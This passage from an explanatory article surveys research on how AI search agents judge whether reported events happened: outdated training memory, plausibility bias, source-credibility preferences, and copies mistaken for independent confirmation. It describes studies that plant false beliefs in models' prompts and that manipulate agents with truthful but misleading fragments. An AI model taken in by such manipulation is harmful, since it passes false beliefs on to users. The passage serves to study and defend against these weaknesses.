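Departures from office caused smaller median falls, of 18.7 and 15 points with the makers' tools. The researchers suggest that models check offices more readily because officeholders change often. But an agent that checks only what changes often will miss deaths, which happen once and make the whole recommendation useless. Phukan and colleagues propose that an agent weigh both how likely an assumption is to be out of date and how much the answer depends on it. Checking every assumption would take too many searches, since an agent that lists speakers is assuming that each of them is alive, and every replacement brings more assumptions. An occurrence question is much easier because the whole answer depends on one fact, so if the event is recent, there is hardly ever a good reason to skip the search.

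The direct questions in this study are in effect questions about whether an event happened. Agents answered them very well at high effort, but low effort can reduce accuracy. With its maker's own search tool, Qwen3.7-Max answered 21% of the direct questions about deaths correctly at low effort and 100% at high effort. Many of the low-effort answers probably came from memory. The high scores do not show that the same agents would have judged the reports correctly on the morning of 3 January, because there had been time for the deaths to reach Wikidata, and probably few of them were as hard to believe as a raid on a presidential residence.

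### What year the model takes it to be

To judge how stale its memory is, an agent needs a rough estimate of the time since its training. AI companies often put the date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before the user's question. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) show that supplying the date may change less than it appears to. They measured which year a model treats as current in two ways. They asked it directly, and they gave it the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", to see which verb it favoured next. A preference for "was" treats the year as past, while "is" or "will" treats it as present or future, so the year at which the preference switches is the current year implied by the model's grammar. In 13 models without later training as assistants, that year fell on average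 within ten months of the end of the training data.

The researchers then stated a current year in the system prompt, trying every year from 1900 to 2250. A small model that they had trained with such prompts gave the stated year when asked in 94.6% of cases, but its verbs matched that year in only 1.7%. Results for larger models varied widely. The best match on verbs was 53.3%, from a model that always gave the right year when asked. Choosing a verb is very different from judging whether a president has fallen, and most of the models were small, so the study does not prove that search agents reason from the wrong year. It does show that an agent can state today's date correctly while some of its habits still fit an earlier one. Perplexity's statement that Maduro "remains" president "as of late 2025", written in January 2026, looks like an example of this.

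An agent also can't simply search for everything after its cutoff and trust its memory for the rest. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's real cutoff may be a few months later than the stated one. Companies also add later facts by hand. The system prompt for a version of Claude with a November 2024 cutoff reportedly stated that Donald Trump had taken office in January 2025. Such an addition corrects one fact without updating related ones. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found a similar problem in Grok, though with a different cause. After the charity published a check of a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, Grok stopped repeating the quotation but began wrongly saying that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

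### Plausibility as a misleading cue

Even after searching, an agent must decide whether to believe what it found, and models are less likely to accept claims that sound implausible. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes tests in which researchers put false statements into a model's prompt and counted how often the model accepted them without attributing them to the prompt. Before any extra training, two models accepted about 78% of the statements that the researchers had generated themselves. They accepted only about 55% of a second set, which consisted mostly of implausible claims about famous people, such as that Harriet Tubman was born in Barnstable. The sets also differed in other ways, so the gap is only suggestive. Rejecting these statements was correct because they were false, but models would presumably be just as resistant to a true but surprising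 news report.

Whether a model believes a report can depend on the kind of publication as well as the content. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, notes that the gossip site TMZ reported Michael Jackson's death in 2009 nearly an hour before the television networks confirmed it. Lai gave four models without search the text of 1,421 real entertainment stories and 379 real hard-news stories from one collection, and asked whether each was real or fake. DeepSeek-V3.2 called 17.5% of the entertainment stories fake but only 7.4% of the hard news. GPT-5.2 called 20.9% of the entertainment stories and 12.1% of the hard news fake. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such errors and showed no meaningful gap between the two kinds of news.

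Lai also had a model rewrite 50 of the entertainment stories in the style of hard news. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected as many as before, and GPT-5.2's rejections rose from 22% to 32%, which suggests that the models were not objecting to the gossipy style. In a sample of 85 errors, the models most often said that nobody could verify claims about someone's private life. They also expressed distrust of entertainment journalism in general. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 that it was an entertainment-news fact-checker corrected about half of its false alarms, but the same instruction hardly helped GPT-5.2.

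DeepSeek-V3.2 was also poor at telling fake stories from real ones. Under the ordinary prompt, it labelled 51.3% of a set of fake entertainment stories as fake, but also 17.5% of real ones. A verdict of "fake" was therefore about three times as likely for a fake story as for a real one. A likelihood ratio of 3 is useful when there is no other evidence, but one competent news report should easily outweigh it.

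Searching does not correct an agent's mistake if the agent interprets the results to fit its first impression. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content*, built a system in which one language model judges a video's content, a second searches the web, and a small network trained on labelled videos combines their verdicts. One genuine video reported that a man had fallen on a building site and that a steel rod had pierced him from the armpit to the back of the head. The first model described this as "a highly improbable scenario" and suggested that somebody had made it up to attract viewers. The second searched for phrases such as "Construction Site Rebar Accident News", found no matching report and treated that as a sign that the story was invented. The system then stopped searching and labelled the video fake, although, as Luo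 and colleagues point out, English-language outlets may not have covered the accident and local ones may have used different words.

A model's sense of what is possible can also be wrong. The first model rejected a genuine video about Joe Biden partly because it dealt with events on 29 February 2024, which the model treated as a nonexistent date even though 2024 was a leap year. Such errors were common in one of the paper's two datasets. Both language models called 107 of its videos fake, but 54 of those were real, by Luo and colleagues' counts. The small network, which had learned from labelled examples, overruled the two models on 41 of the 54. In the other dataset, the two models agreed on "fake" for 149 videos, and only ten were real. Their shared verdict of "fake" was therefore right about 93% of the time in that dataset, compared with about half the time in the first.

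### When scepticism is right

The same system was right about a video claiming that an asteroid had struck the moon, and its reasoning was almost identical. The first model rated the event highly unlikely, and the second found no credible report of it. Astronomers and news organisations everywhere would have reported a large impact on the moon within hours, so finding nothing was strong evidence that it had not happened. An accident on one building site, by contrast, might leave no trace that a few searches could find. The two cases differ in how much the agent should have expected to find if the story were true, not in how improbable the event was.

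It had also been right to doubt the video of Maduro's supposed surrender in December 2025. On 3 January 2026, an announcement by the US president met the same doubt. A photograph in Sullivan (2026), *Trump says U.S. used ‘discombobulator’ weapon in Maduro raid*, shows Maduro arriving at a New York heliport two days later on his way to court.

In its reply about the "meme", Grok in effect counted the improbability of the killing twice, first to doubt that Kirk was dead and then to dismiss the outlets that reported it. An agent that reasons this way can't learn that anything surprising has happened, because it treats each new confirmation as part of the joke. Anonymous accounts often post invented deaths, but several news organisations and the president would be very unlikely to all announce the death of a named man at a named university if he were alive.

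If an event would have happened after an agent's training, the agent's memory can only help set the prior, and the agent should give that memory less weight the more time has passed since training. An agent's statement that there are "no credible reports" is evidence only if the agent has run a search that would have found such reports.

An agent with a low prior should raise its estimate a lot when it finds public statements by people whose lies others could quickly expose, reports from newsrooms that made their own enquiries, or consequences that are hard to fake, such as a court appearance. A vivid picture should raise it much less. On the morning of the raid, the White House had released no photograph of Maduro in custody, and EBU Spotlight found that some of the pictures then circulating were made with Google's AI tools, so an agent that judged the story by its pictures would have rejected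 it.

In the first minutes after a shooting or a raid, better evidence may not exist yet, and "undecided" is the right answer. That answer soon goes out of date, so the agent should search again whenever somebody asks. An improbable claim needs stronger evidence, which the agent can only get by searching more, so it is a mistake for a system to search less when a question looks like a hoax.

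## How agents judge which sources to believe

When reports conflict, an agent has to decide how much to trust each source. That depends partly on the source's general reputation, or how often its reports turn out to be right, and partly on its position to know about this event, meaning whether its people were there, keep the relevant records or can question those who do. If a bus crashes outside a small town, the local police know more about it than a famous newspaper in the capital, whose reporter will probably start by calling them.

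A source may also know the answer and have a reason to lie. Suppose a political prisoner is rumoured to have died, and the government that runs the prison admits 5% of such deaths and denies the rest. If the prisoner is alive, it denies the rumour 99.9% of the time and announces a death by mistake 0.1% of the time. Its denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.999, or about 0.95, and barely changes the probability that he died. Its admission has a ratio of 0.05 / 0.001, or 50. The ratios differ because the government has more to gain from a denial than from an admission.

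*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) separates testimony from claims that a reader can verify. If the reader can check an argument, it doesn't matter who makes it, but testimony also depends on the witness's expertise, access and incentives to deceive. Similarly, a grading scheme in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) passes an agent only if it names the source it defers to and gives a principled reason. One such reason is that a regulator's letter approving a drug is more authoritative than a blog post from before the decision.

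### Which kinds of source models prefer

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how much naming a source changes a model's answer. They gave 13 freely downloadable models two tables about a fictional person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions. The researchers first recorded the probability each model gave each answer when neither table had a source. They then measured how those probabilities changed when they labelled each table with a government agency, a newspaper, a private person or a social media account. They invented all the sources so that the models could not rely on what they had learned about real ones. They also showed each pair of tables in both orders, because many models tend to favour either the first table or the second.

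All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one marked "No source available". Overall, they ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private people and social media accounts last. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. All 13 also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

The study came closest to testing whether models favor sources in a position to know when it compared a newspaper from the same place as the subject with one from elsewhere. Most models preferred the local paper, but only slightly. Models may also have preferred government sources partly because those agencies were in a position to know, since the researchers matched them to the subject, using a civil registry for facts about a person, for example. The questions were about details, but an agent would probably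 have the same preferences when judging whether an event happened.

The ranking is a reasonable default, but it would often fail as a fixed rule. Schuster and colleagues warn that no ranking of sources holds in every context. They cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. They also note that special interests can capture institutions. An agent that always ranked governments above individuals would believe the prison's denial over the account of a prisoner in the next cell.

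Repetition overturned the models' preference for government sources. When the models saw a social media user's table twice, under the same username, and the government's table once, all 13 switched to the user's version. When they instead saw a single table with two users named at the top, they stayed with the government's version. The models were therefore reacting mainly to the repeated text rather than to the number of users who agreed. Telling them to disregard simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Retraining one small model and instructing it to consider credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

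An agent may say it trusts one source but act as if it trusts another. The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model clearly preferred one source when asked and the other when it had to choose between tables from the two sources.

### Whether popularity can stand in for reliability

The models' preference for large newspapers and popular accounts would do little harm if popular sources were also reliable. In *AuthorityBench*, Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) use popularity to measure what they call authority. For 10,000 websites, they use PageRank, a Google score based on how many pages link to a site and on those pages' own scores. For basketball players, films and songs, they count the language editions of Wikipedia that have an article on each. That count measures how famous a subject is and doesn't show whether a source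 is reliable.

Five models tried to estimate these scores, judging items one at a time, in pairs or in lists. For websites, scoring them in pairs usually matched PageRank best. Given only the sites' addresses, the largest model reached a correlation of 0.75 this way, where 1 would be a perfect match. Scoring ten sites at once reached 0.74 and took much less computation. Adding text from each site reduced the correlation for lists of ten from 0.74 to 0.63 for the largest model, and from 0.67 to 0.29 for the smallest Qwen model. Yao and colleagues suggest that several long texts divided the models' attention and drew it to style. Another possible reason is that PageRank is calculated from links, which aren't visible in a page's text. The text did help with pairs of sites whose PageRank was similar. It raised one model's accuracy at picking the higher-ranked site from 52%, about the same as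 guessing, to 84%.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) found that style can mislead models. Six models read a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a figure, then gave their own estimates. A lone dissenter gained influence by describing a plausible method, and gained more by adding valid statistics. Impossible statistics, such as a margin of error far too small for the sample, added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. Yet the models nearly always spotted the impossible margin when they reviewed that claim on its own. Exact times and case numbers might likewise make a web page about an invented event more convincing to an agent.

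Yao and colleagues also tested whether judging authority leads to better answers. They wrote 120 yes-or-no questions on medicine, science and current affairs and collected ten web pages for each. Each of five models scored the pages by their addresses alone and answered from the one, three or five with the highest scores. This raised every model's accuracy, by 6 to 18 percentage points. Qwen3-14B, for example, was right 58% of the time with all ten pages and 77% with only its top-rated page. When it chose the page most relevant to the question instead, it was right only 52% of the time. The gain might be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers chose topics that attract misinformation and a mix of sites with high and low PageRank.

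The filter used the models' own scores, not PageRank, so this result does not show that popularity is a good guide. The difference between the two measures was most useful for official websites. The education department of Xinjiang, a region of China, has a PageRank of 2 because few sites link to it, but one model gave it 9 out of 9. In the same data, social media sites had a slightly higher average PageRank than government sites, 6.0 against 5.7, although anyone can post on them. When the models saw only the addresses, however, they too overrated well-known social media platforms.

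*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) used 132 real news sites with different combinations of popularity and reliability, to separate the effects of the two. A model answered a question with a number, was told that one of the sites gave a certain figure, and answered again. Across 13 models, the size of the change was almost unrelated to the site's popularity (a correlation of 0.07) or its reliability (0.03). When a more reliable and a less reliable site made the same claim, the models changed their answers more for the more reliable one only 51% or 52% of the time. Larger and newer models did no better, though the newest tested was GPT-5. Many of the questions were about obscure statistics, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. A news site's record may be a poor guide to whether it has such a figure right,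 so the models may do better with reports of events.

Popularity is a poor measure of reliability. A site can attract links and readers for reasons unrelated to accuracy, and the source with the best information about a local event may have very few of either. A large newspaper should still be less likely to invent an event, because it has reporters to send and a reputation to protect.

### Recognising the better source and acting on it

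An agent can fail to identify the more reliable source, or identify it but not use that knowledge. Ashkinaze and colleagues found both problems when they asked models to rate each site's reliability before answering again. The models' ratings correlated moderately with experts' ratings (0.41), but the changes in their answers correlated only 0.46 with the models' own ratings. Even so, the models gave reliability more weight when they were asked to rate it first.

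In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested newer models and told them each source's record. In their invented scenarios, two sources disagree about something such as where an object is. One source was right in seven of its last eight reports, and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swapped the two records and measured how much this changed how often the model chose a given answer. A change of 100 points means the model always sided with the source with the better record, and zero means the records made no difference.

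| Model | Correctly identified the better record | Change in choice after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

Zhang and colleagues don't call any of these choices correct, because the scenario doesn't specify which answer is true. But Bayes' rule supports one of them. If only two answers are possible, a source that is right seven times in eight has a likelihood ratio of 7, and one that is right half the time has a ratio of 1. A model with no other evidence should therefore put the odds at 7 to 1 for the better source's answer and choose it every time, as GPT-6 Sol did.

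Clearer instructions made some of the weaker models use the records. Restating the relevant facts before the decision raised the effect of the swap from 1 point to 26 in Qwen3.5-27B. Organising those facts by source and adding a rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64. The same steps did nothing for a smaller Qwen model. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) also reports that models followed explicit information about reliability less consistently than recency.

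### Three ways to use ratings of news outlets

Web pages don't list their publisher's past errors, but an agent could use the ratings of news outlets that some organisations publish. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, tried this with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses outlets for accuracy and political bias. Their dataset, CONFACT, contains 611 claims for which GPT-4 found both supporting and opposing pages among Google's top ten results. Human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 of them. Some of the claims are about whether an event happened, or something close to that, such as whether the footballer Paul Pogba quit the French national team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. The search results on Pogba included conflicting pages from the BBC and Mehr, an Iranian news agency that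 Media Bias/Fact Check rates as untrustworthy.

In the basic system, a program divides the pages into passages and gives a model the five that best match the question. Ge and colleagues added the ratings in three ways:

- Filtering removes pages from outlets with low ratings before the program chooses the passages.
- Weighting adds 0.8 times the outlet's credibility score to each passage's relevance score, so passages from trusted outlets are more likely to reach the model.
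- Description leaves the choice of passages alone but puts an account of the outlet's background next to each one.

The table gives accuracy on all 611 claims when the models answered directly, without first writing out their reasoning.

| Use of ratings | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Filtering | 71.5% | 78.4% | 77.7% |
| Weighting | 67.8% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
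| Description | 73.2% | 79.2% | 79.9% |

Descriptions helped a little, filtering made almost no difference, and weighting made results worse. But 486 of the 611 correct answers are "no", so a program that always answered "no" would be right 79.5% of the time and beat every result in the table except one. Ge and colleagues therefore also report a score that counts "yes" and "no" questions equally, on which that program would get about 44. Descriptions still gave a small benefit on this score, raising Llama's from 66.1 to 68.0 and Mistral's from 70.8 to 73.1.

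Ge and colleagues say weighting did harm because a credible outlet may not have the most relevant passage. A respected newspaper's profile of Pogba could push out a smaller outlet's report of his denial. They also suggest that filtering can remove a false report that the model needs in order to understand what the other pages are refuting. Filtering worked much better in AuthorityBench, but there it kept only the highest-scoring pages from a deliberately mixed set. In CONFACT, it removed only pages from low-rated outlets, and many sites had no rating.

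Much stronger models have since replaced the three in this test, so the accuracy figures are out of date. Newer models may benefit more from the descriptions, since Ge and colleagues attributed Qwen 2's small gain to its difficulty with long inputs. But a better model would not fix the problem with weighting, because the useful passage may already be missing from the model's input.

### Objections to ratings

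People disagree about which outlets deserve good ratings, and a rater's politics may affect the ratings they give. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their system inherits any bias in the ratings it uses. Their own annotators, who were not experts, considered 95.8% of mainstream news sources credible or neutral, whereas the ratings website marked about 30% of them as unreliable. Ashkinaze and colleagues defend ratings by citing a comparison that found broad agreement among the main sets, and they used a score that combines several. Combining ratings makes one organisation's opinions less likely to decide the score, but raters with similar backgrounds could still share a bias.

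Gaps in coverage are a more practical problem for a search agent. According to *WildSEEK* (2026), a study of how language models seek information, Media Bias/Fact Check covers only Western sources. New sites and small local outlets often have no rating anywhere, and the first report of a local event may come from one of them. Ge and colleagues tried to fill the gaps by having a language model write the missing descriptions from 42 web searches about each outlet. Only about 70% of their automatic ratings were correct when tested on outlets that experts had rated. Filtering with the help of these ratings reduced Llama's accuracy from 71.4% to 67.1%. An agent should therefore not count a missing rating against a source.

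An outlet's reliability also varies by subject and over time. A newspaper with excellent political coverage may reprint celebrity rumours without checking them, and a new owner can make a reliable outlet unreliable within months. Ratings don't help an agent spot a fake site, which can copy a newspaper's name and design and use a slightly different web address. An agent that looks up the name will give the fake the real newspaper's rating, while one that looks up the exact address will probably find no rating. To catch the fake, an agent has to look for the story on the newspaper's own site.

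When an agent is deciding whether an event happened, an outlet's rating can at most suggest how often that outlet publishes false reports in general. The agent still has to consider how the outlet could know about this event and whether it would gain from a false report. The article often shows how the outlet knows, by naming a witness, a document or an official.

### True reports that suggest a false conclusion

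Even perfect source ratings would not prevent an agent from drawing a false conclusion from true reports. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) showed 14 models true fragments of information about six news events. Together, the fragments suggested rumours that none of them established. Twelve of the models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. In one case, the posts placed a police officer at the start of an attack and later reported his death, and a model concluded that he was the first victim. The systems still accepted more than half of the rumours when several agents voted or another model reviewed their reasoning alongside the original posts.

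An agent can guard against this by checking whether any single page reports the event. Hu and colleagues built a tool that looks for such direct support and warns the model when it finds none. The tool raised the accuracy of four models' decisions by 5.6 to 29 percentage points. The check is too strict for some true conclusions that follow only from combining pages. If one page names a new finance minister and another shows the old one starting a job at a bank, the old minister has clearly left office, though neither page reports a departure. The pages do not establish that he resigned, since the prime minister may have dismissed him.

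## Copies mistaken for independent confirmation

Even when every retrieved page reports the event directly, they may all repeat one original report. In the bridge example, a copy added nothing to the first report, so an agent needs to know how many of its pages contain separately gathered information, which a list of search results does not show.

### How one report becomes many pages

News agencies such as Reuters and the Associated Press sell their stories to newspapers and broadcasters, which often print them almost unchanged. A company that owns several newspapers can run one article in all of them. Publishers also syndicate their articles, which means licensing them to outlets they don't own. Companies and public bodies send out press releases that some outlets reproduce, and aggregator sites republish articles from other sites. A language model can reword any of these texts within seconds.

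In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) measured copying in 200,000 English news articles published between 2017 and 2019. Their software linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share must be higher, because the sample held only about 28% of its source archive and left out many articles' copies. Most groups of near-copies involved just two outlets, but 165 involved more than ten. The articles also predate today's chatbots, so machine rewriting would add to the total.

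The researchers then examined 150 of the linked pairs. In 52, both outlets had run the same agency story. Another 40 came from newspapers with the same owner, 22 from syndication, 8 from press releases and 1 from an aggregator. The remaining 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages. An AI assistant drafted these labels, but two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs without seeing the drafts and agreed every time on whether one article depended on the other or on a shared source. An agent that looked only for agency credits would miss many of these copies, since shared ownership and syndication accounted for 62 pairs, more than the 52 from agencies.

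### What independence requires

*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) gives a strict definition of independence for AI agents with long-term memory. It traces each report back to its roots, the places where its information entered the record. Two reports are independent only if each has at least one acceptable root and they have none in common, so a page of unknown origin can't confirm anything.

The roots also depend on the claim. Suppose two reporters hear a mayor announce that a bridge has collapsed. They are separate witnesses to the announcement, but their reports of the collapse share one root, the mayor. If one of them then drives to the river and sees the wreckage, her article has a second root. The two articles are still not independent under the strict definition, because both rely on the mayor. An agent would do better to count the roots, two in this case, instead of the articles. *Record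 Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) similarly ties independence to where the information relevant to a claim originated, not to the number of web addresses.

Current systems often mistake copies for independent confirmation, even when their answers are right. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* found that, in a third of the answers examined, a deployed assistant cited several pages that all traced back to one source.

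### Whether models treat copies as confirmation

Metales and colleagues wrote 80 false claims about invented people and asked four language models whether each was true. They presented the claims with no report, with one report, or with several from different invented outlets. Some versions included a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. The table shows how many of the false claims each model accepted.

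| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies and the note | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Llama 3.2 and phi4 made the mistake of accepting many more claims after seeing two reprints of the same report than after seeing one report. The increases for the two Gemini models were not statistically significant, though Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted nearly everything after one report. Accepting a claim based on one report is not necessarily a mistake. The models had no other information about these people, and they accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates.

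Part of the effect came from the variety of outlets. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Ordinary wire stories have this variety because each newspaper publishes them under its own name.

Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note most consistently, but it did not count sources correctly either. Three reprints of one story are about as strong as one report, so the note should have lowered the model's acceptance rate to about 64%. Instead, the rate fell to zero, and the model rejected the true claims too. When "Unsure" was also an option, the model chose it for every claim with the note, which is easier to defend. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) also warns that an instruction about shared sources can reduce the weight given to evidence that is not a copy.

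Machine rewriting has made different wording poor evidence of separate reporting. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim that appeared in three different wordings when it wasn't told that the three versions were rewrites of one story. When it was told this in a note, its acceptance fell to 36%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still accepted 97% with the same note.

All four models are small or old by current standards. Llama 3.2 has only 3 billion parameters and phi4 has 14 billion, and Google has since released newer Gemini models. Results for other models are mixed. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, supplying four copies of one record shifted six models' decisions by 9 to 52 percentage points. But *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models strongly discounted exact repetition. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues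 (2026) found that further misleading documents after the first had limited influence on the open-source research agents DeerFlow and WebThinker. That isn't very reassuring, because one document was sometimes enough to mislead them.

The most relevant experiment for search agents is *Evidence Laundering*, by Zhou, Huang and colleagues, which tested agents that run many searches and write up the results. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) report in *EchoSpec* that these agents treated paraphrased copies of one false claim as independent support. A filter that merged pages with a shared writing structure reduced the effect, but it depends on the copies sharing that structure, and it can't recover a primary source that the copies have pushed out of the search results.

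### Detecting copies from their text

The software that Metales and colleagues used to find copies compares sequences of five consecutive words. For any two articles, it estimates what fraction of all the distinct sequences in the pair appear in both. If the fraction is at least 0.6, it marks the articles as near-copies.

Comparing every pair among 200,000 articles would take about 20 billion comparisons, so the software uses a shortcut called MinHash. It assigns a random-looking number to each five-word sequence and keeps only the smallest number from each article. The chance that two articles have the same smallest number equals the fraction of sequences they share. The software repeats this with 64 different numberings, and the proportion of matches estimates that fraction. It puts articles whose numbers partly match into the same bins and compares only articles that share a bin. It then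 joins linked pairs into chains, so if one article matches a second and the second matches a third, all three belong to one chain.

This works well for reprints. The researchers edited 200 articles as a newspaper might, removing the agency credit and the first line and cutting the last 30%, and the software still matched 92% of them to their originals. But it matched none of the 200 rewrites by phi4, and none by Llama 3.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Small changes in wording can prevent a match. The sentence "Police said the bridge collapsed shortly after noon" contains four sequences of five words, and replacing "collapsed" with "fell" changes all four.

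Metales and colleagues tried to catch rewrites by comparing details that usually survive rewording. Their entity-novelty test lists the names, places, dates, figures and quotations in the later of two similar articles and calculates the share missing from the earlier one. If the later article contains ten such details and eight also appear in the earlier one, its novelty is 0.2. Any article scoring below 0.4 is classed as a copy. Independent reporting usually turns up another witness or figure, which raises the score.

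The novelty test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports. When phi4 was told to add a few invented details, the test caught 74%. It flagged only 17% of 63 pairs of articles that journalists had written from the same source, because journalists usually add names and figures. Word overlap was better at separating these pairs from independent reports, since some of the articles kept long passages of the original. TF-IDF, an older technique that compares articles by their less common words, was about as good as the novelty test at recognising machine rewrites.

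A more dangerous weakness for an agent deciding whether an event happened is that the test compares names and figures but not what the articles say about them. As Metales and colleagues point out, "the minister confirmed" and "the minister denied" can score as copies. If the software then keeps only the earlier article, the agent may never see the denial.

*Beyond Representational Similarity* (2026) detects copying by measuring how much more predictable a text becomes to a language model when the model is also given the suspected source. The method scored 0.94 on a benchmark of machine-written plagiarism, where a score of 1 means no missed copies and no false alarms. It is promising for checking whether one page rewrites another, but the agent must first find the suspected source.

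### Showing the model one report per chain

A note did not stop phi4 or Llama 3.2 from counting copies, so Metales and colleagues tried removing the copies before the models saw them. They inserted true and false claims into real news articles and grouped the articles with both detectors. The models then saw either every report or only the earliest from each chain, and decided which claims to accept for training another model. For each report, the models saw only the outlet's name and the sentence containing the claim.

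| Claims accepted | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, in reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| False, in machine rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| False, in rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| False, from two colluding sources | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

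The first row overstates how well the method works, because the researchers had used the same software to find those reprints. The results for rewrites don't have this problem. Llama 3.2 lost more true claims than phi4 did because repetition had also led it to accept true claims. In a separate simulation, all four models from the earlier experiment accepted fewer copied lies when shown one report per chain. The benefit was smallest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which tends to accept the first report anyway.

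The researchers also tried a fixed rule that accepts a claim once two separate chains report it, without asking a model. With both detectors, the rule let through 1% of the false claims in reprints and 10% of those in machine rewrites, fewer than phi4 did with one report per chain, and it accepted about as many true claims. When the rewriter invented details, it let through 45%. The rule depends heavily on the detectors, because any copy they miss looks like a second source. The word-sequence detector alone misses 8% of edited reprints, so it has a 57% chance of missing at least one of ten copies (1 − 0.92¹⁰), and a liar could raise that chance by publishing more. The rule also rejected every true claim that came from a single source, and half of the true claims did.

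### Many routes to one source

An agent that follows links can also mistake repetition for confirmation. A study's result may appear in its conclusion, a table and a later summary, but an agent that visits all three has found only one study. In *GraphEcho*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built networks of linked items on 800 fictional claims. Some networks had several routes to one study, and others had routes to several studies with the same wording.

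When the models simply read the evidence, they differed in how they treated repetition. Qwen3-4B gave a claim a probability of 87.5% with one route to one supporting study, 95% with five routes to that study and 95.4% with five separate studies, so it barely distinguished repetition from new evidence. GPT-5-mini's estimate was 76.2% with one route, 71.7% with five routes to the same study and 79.6% with five separate studies.

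The researchers then let the models explore the networks in up to six moves. One study supported each claim and another contradicted it, so the correct verdict was "mixed". When the researchers added four more routes to the supporting study, the share of moves that returned to already-seen evidence rose by 6 to 39 percentage points across all four models tested. Accuracy did not always fall, but GPT-5-mini's fell by 62 points.

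Across a wider set of cases, Qwen3-4B was right 42.5% of the time when it could see where each item came from. Telling it to count distinct origins barely changed its accuracy (42.1%). Grouping all items that traced back to the same study before the model saw them raised its accuracy to 83.3%. In the news experiment, too, changing what the models saw worked better than explaining it to them.

Training Qwen3-4B to avoid repetition raised its accuracy slightly further, to 87.1%, but also made it look at fewer sources. In networks with five supporting studies and one opposing study, it reached only about a third of the studies. It might read one on each side, then stop and call the evidence mixed without finding the other four supporting studies. On real scientific claims, the training reduced repetition but lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. An agent that stops reading copies should use the time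 it saves to look for new sources.

### Errors that return through generated pages

Language models can keep producing new pages from one false report, because the articles they write become source material for other models. The mistaken summaries of Wired's chatbot test probably arose in a similar way. Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, simulated this process with four models and twelve facts, each paired with a false alternative. The models wrote short articles over five rounds from a mix of accurate and inaccurate material. From the third round, some writers also received articles from the previous round, while others received more of the original material instead.

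By the last round, 92 of the 96 articles by writers who received earlier articles contained the complete false claim, compared with 85 of 96 in the other group. But only 14 of those 96 articles endorsed the claim, compared with 22 in the other group. The writers had become more cautious but still passed the error on. For example, one false claim placed a NASA briefing in Houston instead of Washington, and an article reported that "Most community posts place the event in Houston". Another model can easily repeat that sentence, and an agent might take it as evidence of many witnesses, although it adds no independent source.

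The differences amount to a few articles out of 96, and the outside material favoured the false version by three to one. However, the pattern was the same when a second model labelled the articles. Liu also replaced the false details in some of the earlier articles with vague wording, but the next writers repeated those details almost as often, since the outside material still contained the error. Removing errors from generated pages may therefore do little while the false report they came from remains available. Liu recommends that search systems record which pages derive from which, so that they don't give too much weight to many rewrites of one account.

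### Tracing pages to their original reports

Few pages carry such a record, so an agent usually has to reconstruct their origins itself. Metales and colleagues list several clues that journalists use, including agency credits, ownership, publication times and shared errors, though their detectors did not use them. An agent could combine these clues as follows:

1. Find the passage on each page that says the event happened, and note whom it credits, such as an agency, another outlet, an official or the page's own reporter.
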